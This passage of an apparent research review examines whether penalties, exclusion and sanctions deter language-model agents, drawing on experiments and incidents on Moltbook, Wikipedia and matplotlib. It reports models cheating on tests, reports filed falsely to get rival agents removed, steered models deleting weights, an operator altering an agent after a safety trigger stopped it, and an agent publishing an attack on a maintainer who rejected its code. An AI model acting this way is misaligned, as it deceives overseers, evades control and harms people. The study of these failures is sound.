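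A clear instruction worked far better than the auditor or the threat. Ozer and Nti told the models in the prompt that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that they should leave the test failing and report the conflict. The seven models then cheated in none of their 280 attempts. A wrong guess about which instruction mattered more may therefore explain much of the earlier cheating. It does not explain all of it, because the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cases of cheating, and called the solution a hack or cheating in about a third. Still, an enforcer who can write the prompt should try a plain instruction before a penalty. In an open system, however, the agent's operator usually writes the prompt.

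The workplace dilemmas also show that a model's role can strongly influence its response to threats. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses, such as stress and a drive for self-preservation. In this human role, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. The threat's large effect on a model playing a person fits the imitation explanation well.

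Ozer and Nti also measured patience, which matters for exclusion because an excluded agent loses future payoffs. They asked the models to choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Telling a model that it was under pressure raised its discount rate for later payments 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold after an earlier round of the same questions. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request to answer differently.

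The exclusion condition treats *d*, the weight an agent gives to its next payoff, as fixed. If a language model's patience depends this much on the conversation, a threat of exclusion that deters it in one conversation may fail in another. But the payments were hypothetical, and a model might be more consistent about losses that affect its actual task.

### Representations of pain inside models

Researchers can also look for something like pain inside a model. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) recorded these numbers for sentences about pain and for comparison sentences about fear, anger, misfortune, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. They subtracted the average for the comparison sentences from the average for the pain sentences to get a direction that represents pain. They found such a direction in all 25 open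 models they examined. It responded when someone in a conversation directed harm at the model, but not when the text described a user's suffering.

The researchers then added the direction to the models' internal numbers, a technique called steering. As the steering got stronger, the models' answers to neutral prompts went from vague discomfort to expressions of worthlessness and failure. In another test, the models had to press one of two buttons. Steered versions of Qwen 2.5, and versions that had received additional training, chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% for unsteered models. These versions often made the harmful choice even when the button offered no relief.

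People usually try to end pain, which is why the threat of it can deter them. The steered models made harmful choices that gained them nothing, and Tagliabue and colleagues think the pain direction disrupted the models' avoidance of harm more than it made them seek relief. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a penalty that produced this state could make an agent behave worse.

The finding weakens the simplest version of the imitation explanation, in which "pain" is just a word that tends to appear near certain other words, because the models have an internal representation of pain that affects what they do. But its effects differ from those of a deterrent, and *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) concludes that language models do not report pain states that researchers have injected into them. An enforcer therefore could not rely on a model's own account to tell whether a penalty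 had produced such a state.

### Groups that can choose whether to punish

Agents in a group game can lose tokens, which is a more definite loss than a feeling described in a prompt. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, using a design that economists developed for people. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, gets 20 tokens, and decides how many to put in its group's common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members, regardless of how much each put in.

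In one of the groups, members can also sanction each other. They get another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions and keep those they don't use. One token spent on a reward gives another member one token, while one token spent on a punishment takes three away. If nobody uses sanctions, an agent in this group earns 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

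Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions. An agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6, so it would gain about 15.4 by contributing nothing. If the six others each spend one token to punish an agent that contributes nothing, that agent loses 18 tokens, which is enough to deter it if it tries to maximize its tokens and expects the punishment. But punishing also reduces the punisher's own payoff, as in Axelrod's norms game.

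The table compares the models with people who played an earlier version of the game. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| **Other models** | | | | |
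| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
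| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B contributed as much as the human participants, but it used rewards, while they mostly used punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

Deterrence can't account for all the cooperation. GPT-4o mini contributed at least 15 tokens in 83% of cases but joined the group with sanctions in only 59%, so in at least 24% of cases it contributed that much where nobody could punish or reward it. The prompts did not suggest a goal or any expected behaviour, but they called the task a "public goods game", and the model's training data may include many accounts of such games in which generosity is the admirable choice. When the researchers tried a prompt that told a story, along with other payoffs, Llama 3.3 70B still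 cooperated and o1-mini still did not.

The reasoning model o1-mini came closest to a calculating agent. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because the group it had joined had no means of enforcing cooperation. Such an agent might contribute if it faced certain punishment, but here it could avoid punishment by joining the group without sanctions. Across the experiment, o1-mini earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, about the same as if nobody had contributed.

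These results do not show that better reasoning always makes models selfish. The tests covered only a few model families in early 2025, and o3-mini at medium effort chose the group with sanctions every time. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's much later study never cheated, though that was a different kind of task. A version of the game without a sanction-free group would test deterrence better, especially if the researchers reduced the punishment from three tokens to one or none.

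### When agents abuse the power to exclude

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave agents the power to get each other removed. A removed agent gets no further reward, which makes this a test of exclusion. The experiments use three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- **Social media:** Agents advertise products and earn a point for every vote from 64 simulated users. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
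- **Chatbots:** Two agents answer the same request, and the one that more simulated users prefer gets a point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
- **Fishing:** Agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and decide how many to catch. If they take too many, the stock can collapse. The norms, based on a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reports.

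Half of the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by training a model further on bad medical advice and insecure computer code, which have nothing to do with the three environments. The good agents in those runs received equivalent training on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents were instead prompted to win at all costs, and some of their prompts also included a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system.

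All agents knew the norms and could report violations. Under the simplest rule, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, a single report immediately removed its target. The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, but they also filed false reports against competitors. With the specially trained agents, the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot environments.

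In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. An agent that fishes gains most from the removal of those who catch too much, because they leave less for everyone else. Agents that sell products or answer questions gain from the removal of any rival, honest or not. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had expected competing businesses to exclude rivals without provocation for the same reason.

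The difference suggests that these agents used reports when it served their interests. Some of them explicitly reasoned about eliminating competitors, which none of the good agents did. But imitation may also partly explain their behavior, since training on bad advice could make a model act like an unscrupulous character in general. Agents prompted to abuse reports were following an instruction. The prompted agents were also less selective. Those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

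### Checking reports and tracking reliability

Ye and Steinhardt then kept the reports and the penalty but changed how one leads to the other. In the first improved version, Checked, a small language model examines the target's recent actions and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. False reporters still risk nothing and can try again in the next round. A second version, Backfire, removes the reporter whenever the check rejects its report, even if the reporter made an honest mistake.

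The remaining two mechanisms give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has the score

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

so a new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports someone, its score is added to the target's total. The mechanism checks the target only once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a score of 0.1 needs support from others.

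An agent can exploit this by mixing true and false reports. If half of its reports are false, its score never falls below one half, so two such agents can always trigger a check. The last mechanism, EscRepVote, therefore makes each false report count for more than the one before. The first false report adds *k* to the denominator instead of 1, the second adds 2*k*, the third 3*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, the scores change as follows.

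| True and false reports so far | Score in RepVote | Score with a fixed penalty of 3 | Score in EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The fixed penalty lowers the score faster than RepVote does, but the score levels off at 0.25. In EscRepVote the score keeps falling towards zero, and after ten reports of each kind the agent would need nine other agents like it to trigger a check. One early mistake does less damage, because later accurate reports can make up for it.

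Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the share of violators removed (the true positive rate) and the share of compliant agents removed by mistake (the false positive rate). They summarised both rates in a single figure, which is 1 if a mechanism removes agents at random and higher if it is better at telling violators from compliant agents. The table gives this figure for the specially trained bad agents and for those explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

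| Mechanism | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Social media, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishing, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

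Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as Naive did when both removed the same share of violators. No mechanism was best in every test. Backfire did extremely well against agents that constantly filed false reports, since every rejected report removed one of them, but it did worse than chance against the trained agents in the chatbot environment. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, so a designer who does not know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with it.

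The results depend on the judgments of language models, both inside the mechanisms and in the final count. The judge for the final count agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a clever agent could try to deceive the judge directly, though their bad agents did not try this.

Like the violation rates in the earlier simulations of exclusion, these figures are evidence of incapacitation, not deterrence. The bad agents kept breaking norms even though a single report could end their rewards. To test deterrence, the researchers would have to compare how often the same agents break norms when reports have consequences and when they have none.

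### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose a language model replaces the earlier file-sharing agent, for which a penalty of 40 downloads just offsets the gain from not sharing. The network announces and applies the penalty, and the agent has a record of its past losses. Researchers could then change one feature at a time.

| Change | Deterred agent | Imitating agent | Agent that follows implied instructions |
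|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the penalty from 30 to 50 downloads | Starts to share | Changes little, as both sound like threats | Shares in both cases |
| Take 50 points from a score that affects nothing | Does not share | May still share | Shares |
| Describe the loss of 50 downloads in dull technical terms | Shares | Shares less often | Shares |
| Apply the penalty equally often to agents that share | Does not share | May still share | Shares |
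| Add that nobody minds whether the agent shares, but keep the penalty of 50 | Shares | May still share | Has no reason to share |

No single row is conclusive, and a model might be partly deterred and partly obedient. But an agent that matched the first column in every row would be responding to the loss itself.

Some existing designs contain parts of this test. The pointless threats resemble the second row. *Artificial Effort* (2026) varies whether the model is offered money and whether it is given a standard role or a human one. If money has an effect only in the human role, imitation is the likelier explanation. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the size of the penalty, as in the first row. In one version, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 100. A model that maximises its expected score, as the prompt tells it to, should answer only if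 it is more than 99% sure. If the penalty were 1 point, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

Researchers would also need to test each row with many wordings. In Salinas and Morstatter's tests, adding a single space to the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, so adding a sentence about a penalty could easily change answers for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

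## How misbehaving agents are dealt with in deployed systems

File-sharing networks have had to deal with members that download without sharing. Gnutella let users download files from one another's computers even if they shared none. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled its messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. Free riding was about equally common in every internet domain, so banning one group of users would not have solved the problem. Users who did share did not necessarily have files that others wanted, and a rule that only checked whether they shared a folder would not have detected this.

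Adar and Huberman feared that free riding might cause systems like Gnutella to collapse. Five years later, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that the network's performance was getting worse, though not everyone who measured Gnutella around that time thought free riding was increasing. The network had still survived, presumably because a small minority of users kept serving everyone else.

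BitTorrent made refusal automatic. Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* that people who download the same file at the same time upload pieces of it to each other, and the program plays tit-for-tat, favouring those who send pieces in return. Nobody has to vote or keep a record of reputations, because each copy of the program can measure what it receives. In the deterrence condition, *p* is therefore close to 1, and *L* is the download speed that a free rider loses. But once the download is complete, the user needs no more pieces, so *L* drops to zero and tit-for-tat gives him no reason to stay and upload to latecomers.

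Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?*, called BitTorrent extremely successful but showed that a strategic program could exploit it. In their model, every peer contributed some resources that did not directly improve its own downloads. They used this result to design BitTyrant, a program that contributes more selectively.

In both BitTorrent and Gnutella, people choose the settings. If a user sets the upload limit to zero, the program uploads nothing, even when other peers slow its downloads. The user may notice and raise the limit, or install something like BitTyrant. BitTorrent is therefore evidence that refusing to upload to free riders can influence people through their programs, but not that it deters the programs themselves. That influence is hard to measure, since many users probably never change the settings. Comparing BitTorrent with Gnutella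 doesn't isolate it, because the two systems differ in much more than how they treat free riders.

### Rebukes on Moltbook

A person who runs a language model agent may choose the model and write some instructions, but leave the agent to decide what to do next. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with communities, comments, and votes for and against each post. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its operator's computer. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and follows it.

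For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. The comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. Posts received 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. Downvotes were rare even though an automatic classifier labelled 7.2% of the posts and comments it examined as malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

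Two other studies reached a different conclusion because they counted words instead of votes. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act, and found that these posts drew a larger share of warnings than the rest. But they put a post in this group if it contained even one word such as "use", "run" or "should", and counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a term such as "unsafe" or "risky". A friendly reply about the risks of a software tool would count as enforcement, even if the post had broken no norm.

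*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of unwelcome behaviour. Agents trading a digital token through a scheme called mbc-20 flooded Moltbook with machine-readable orders, which made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. The orders also appeared in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with trading. In such communities, 886 posts discussed the flood, and 305 of them were complaints, including one that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

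These complaints are better evidence of disapproval than a keyword is, but they were separate posts, and an agent that publishes trading orders in bulk may never read them. The site carried nearly 600,000 such orders in about a month, some in communities devoted to trading. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether any complaint reached an offender or led anyone else to act.

### Whether the rebuked agents changed

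*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and finds that agents almost never return to a discussion after someone has challenged them. When they did return, they often made a substantive correction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents rarely follow up on their own posts in general. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the original poster never commented.

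Agents that ignore a discussion might still learn from votes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by dividing each agent's posts into groups of, for example, ten. They checked whether the next group was closer in meaning to the three highest-scoring posts and further from the three lowest-scoring ones. The results were nearly identical when they shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no visible influence on what agents wrote next. However, 99.1% of posts on Moltbook received no downvotes, so a low score usually meant that other agents had ignored a post, not that they disapproved of it. The test is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to a lack of praise than of how they respond to disapproval.

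Feng and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially if they were popular. Both results can be true, because this one concerns how much agents wrote and the other concerns what they wrote about. But the increase may have had another cause. On 5 February, Moltbook changed its checklist so that agents visited every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent whose most upvoted post came before that date would probably have posted more afterwards even without the votes.

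Changes to Moltbook's own rules had much larger effects than anything the agents did to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the instruction files and compared activity before and after each change.

| Change | What happened | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: new agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and join 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | Posts hardly fell, and averaged 3.6, above the stated limit |
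| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| About 1 March: new checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Several instructions changed at once |

No group of agents kept the old rules for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in activity the cryptocurrency ban caused. The trading flood that Feng and colleagues describe had peaked five days before the ban, so part of the drop may just have been the flood ending. Still, activity fell so much on the first day that coincidence is unlikely to explain it.

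As Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them, these changes did not threaten agents with a loss. They were regimentation where Moltbook's servers rejected an action, and instructions where agents read a new sentence and followed it, as the models did in Ozer and Nti's programming tests. Instructions did not always change what agents did. Around 1 March, Moltbook made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet authors took part in 12.7% of threads over the next four days, compared with 13.1% before.

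Threatening to exclude agents from Moltbook would probably have had little effect. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% took their last recorded action more than two days before the data ended. Some may have returned later, but most operators seem to have lost interest quickly. Such agents had few future posts to lose, and Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that Moltbook offered no reward for taking part.

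It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that operators write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can configure it to send spam. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name. A post that ignored a rebuke might therefore have come from a model, a script or a person.

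### Blocked on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia and in open-source software projects, people decide whether an agent may take part, and they have blocked several. The best documented case on Wikipedia is TomWikiAssist, an account that wrote articles on topics such as AI safety. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives a detailed history. After volunteers flagged the account's writing as machine-made on 6 March 2026, the account disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw.

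One Wikipedia editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account, which according to Gizmodo had been running bot scripts without approval. Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors exchange messages. When the editor who had blocked the account asked there what the agent's purpose had been, it answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent complained that the editor had harassed it and asked uninvolved editors to file a formal complaint on its behalf. Wikipedia then also revoked its access to the talk page.

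The agent moved to its own blog and to Moltbook, where it called the block fair but described the editors who had questioned it as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one of its posts: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." The agent had used its remaining access to object rather than to seek approval or offer to follow the rules, though the post reads like the words of a person hurt by exclusion.

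The operator's response mattered more. The editor whom the agent had accused searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two uses of the string. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* reports that the operator considered the block an overreaction. If the editor read the record correctly, the operator responded to the attempt to stop the agent by making it harder to stop, though the block still held.

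A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, appeared on 19 March. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. It went quiet and Wikipedia blocked it. Nobody has explained whether the agent reacted to being caught or its operator switched it off. Operators who use such proxies could also return under a new account with little risk of being recognized.

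### Turned away by open-source projects

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Many maintainers now receive more machine-written pull requests than they want to read. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes how maintainers close unwanted pull requests and sometimes ban the author, for instance after a new account has opened several in a short time. In most of the cases studied, the maintainers gave no comment or review. This saves them time, but the agent and its operator aren't told which rule the agent broke.

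Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, forbids agents to open pull requests or post comments. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later published an apology but left the first post online.

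Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on The Shamblog that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The anonymous operator said he had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and had otherwise given it very little guidance. He denied ordering or reading the attack. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, he replied, "you should act more professional". He left it running for six days after the attack. The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and another not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

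With such a file, criticism could provoke the agent instead of restraining it. This explanation depends on the operator's honesty. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. It may have stopped because of the request or the publicity, or because the operator had finished what he called a "social experiment", a description reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

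*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares matplotlib's policy with those of other projects. Matplotlib's was the only policy that explicitly prohibited agents and stated consequences, and the only one enforced against the agent MJ Rathbun. The others relied on reviewers' judgment or community norms, which did not stop the agent from submitting more requests. None of the policies limited how many requests an account could make, although such a limit had reduced activity on Moltbook.

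### Threats to people and instructions to agents

Most of these measures were forms of incapacitation. The block kept TomWikiAssist from editing regardless of its goals, and closing the pull request kept MJ Rathbun's code out of matplotlib. Neither account of the incidents mentions retraining. The operators changed code or sent instructions, and most people who rent a model from its developer can do no more than that. Shambaugh's request put some pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator, while TomWikiAssist's operator came under scrutiny because his agent had named him.

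The written threats were aimed at people. Matplotlib's policy warns that it "may ban and/or report users to GitHub" if they harm the project through irresponsible use of AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) documents that some projects also write to agents directly. One policy reads, "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs" (pull requests). The sentence sets a norm for agents but names no penalty. It should work on an agent that follows instructions it comes across, unless its operator has told it to ignore them.

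A ban from a single project could hardly deter agents that are already forbidden to submit code there. Suppose an agent's only use for matplotlib is to have its code accepted. It gets nothing accepted whether it obeys the rule and submits nothing or breaks the rule and is banned. The ban leaves it no worse off than obeying would, so *L* is zero, and even a small chance that a maintainer will fail to notice makes the attempt worthwhile. A report to GitHub could deter it, because an agent that loses its GitHub account also loses access to projects that would have welcomed it.

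A project could make its ban more effective by admitting agents on conditions, such as a limit of one request a week and a named person responsible for the code. Agents that met the conditions would then have access that a ban could take away. Wikipedia's approval process for bots, which TomWikiAssist had skipped, is a version of this. But the policy Wikipedia adopted on 20 March prohibits article text written by language models, so an agent meant to write articles can no longer earn permission to do so by behaving well.

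Deterrence may have worked in cases that nobody recorded. An agent that reads a project's policy and goes elsewhere leaves no closed request, block log entry or angry blog post. The known cases are therefore mostly failures of deterrence, and they overrepresent agents that identified themselves as agents. Projects could correct for this by each introducing a warning at a different time and counting machine-written requests before and after, though they would still have to recognise requests from agents that did not identify themselves.

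A more basic problem with putting pressure on operators is that someone has to find them. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun as unknown. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. If one company had cut him off, he could have continued with the others.
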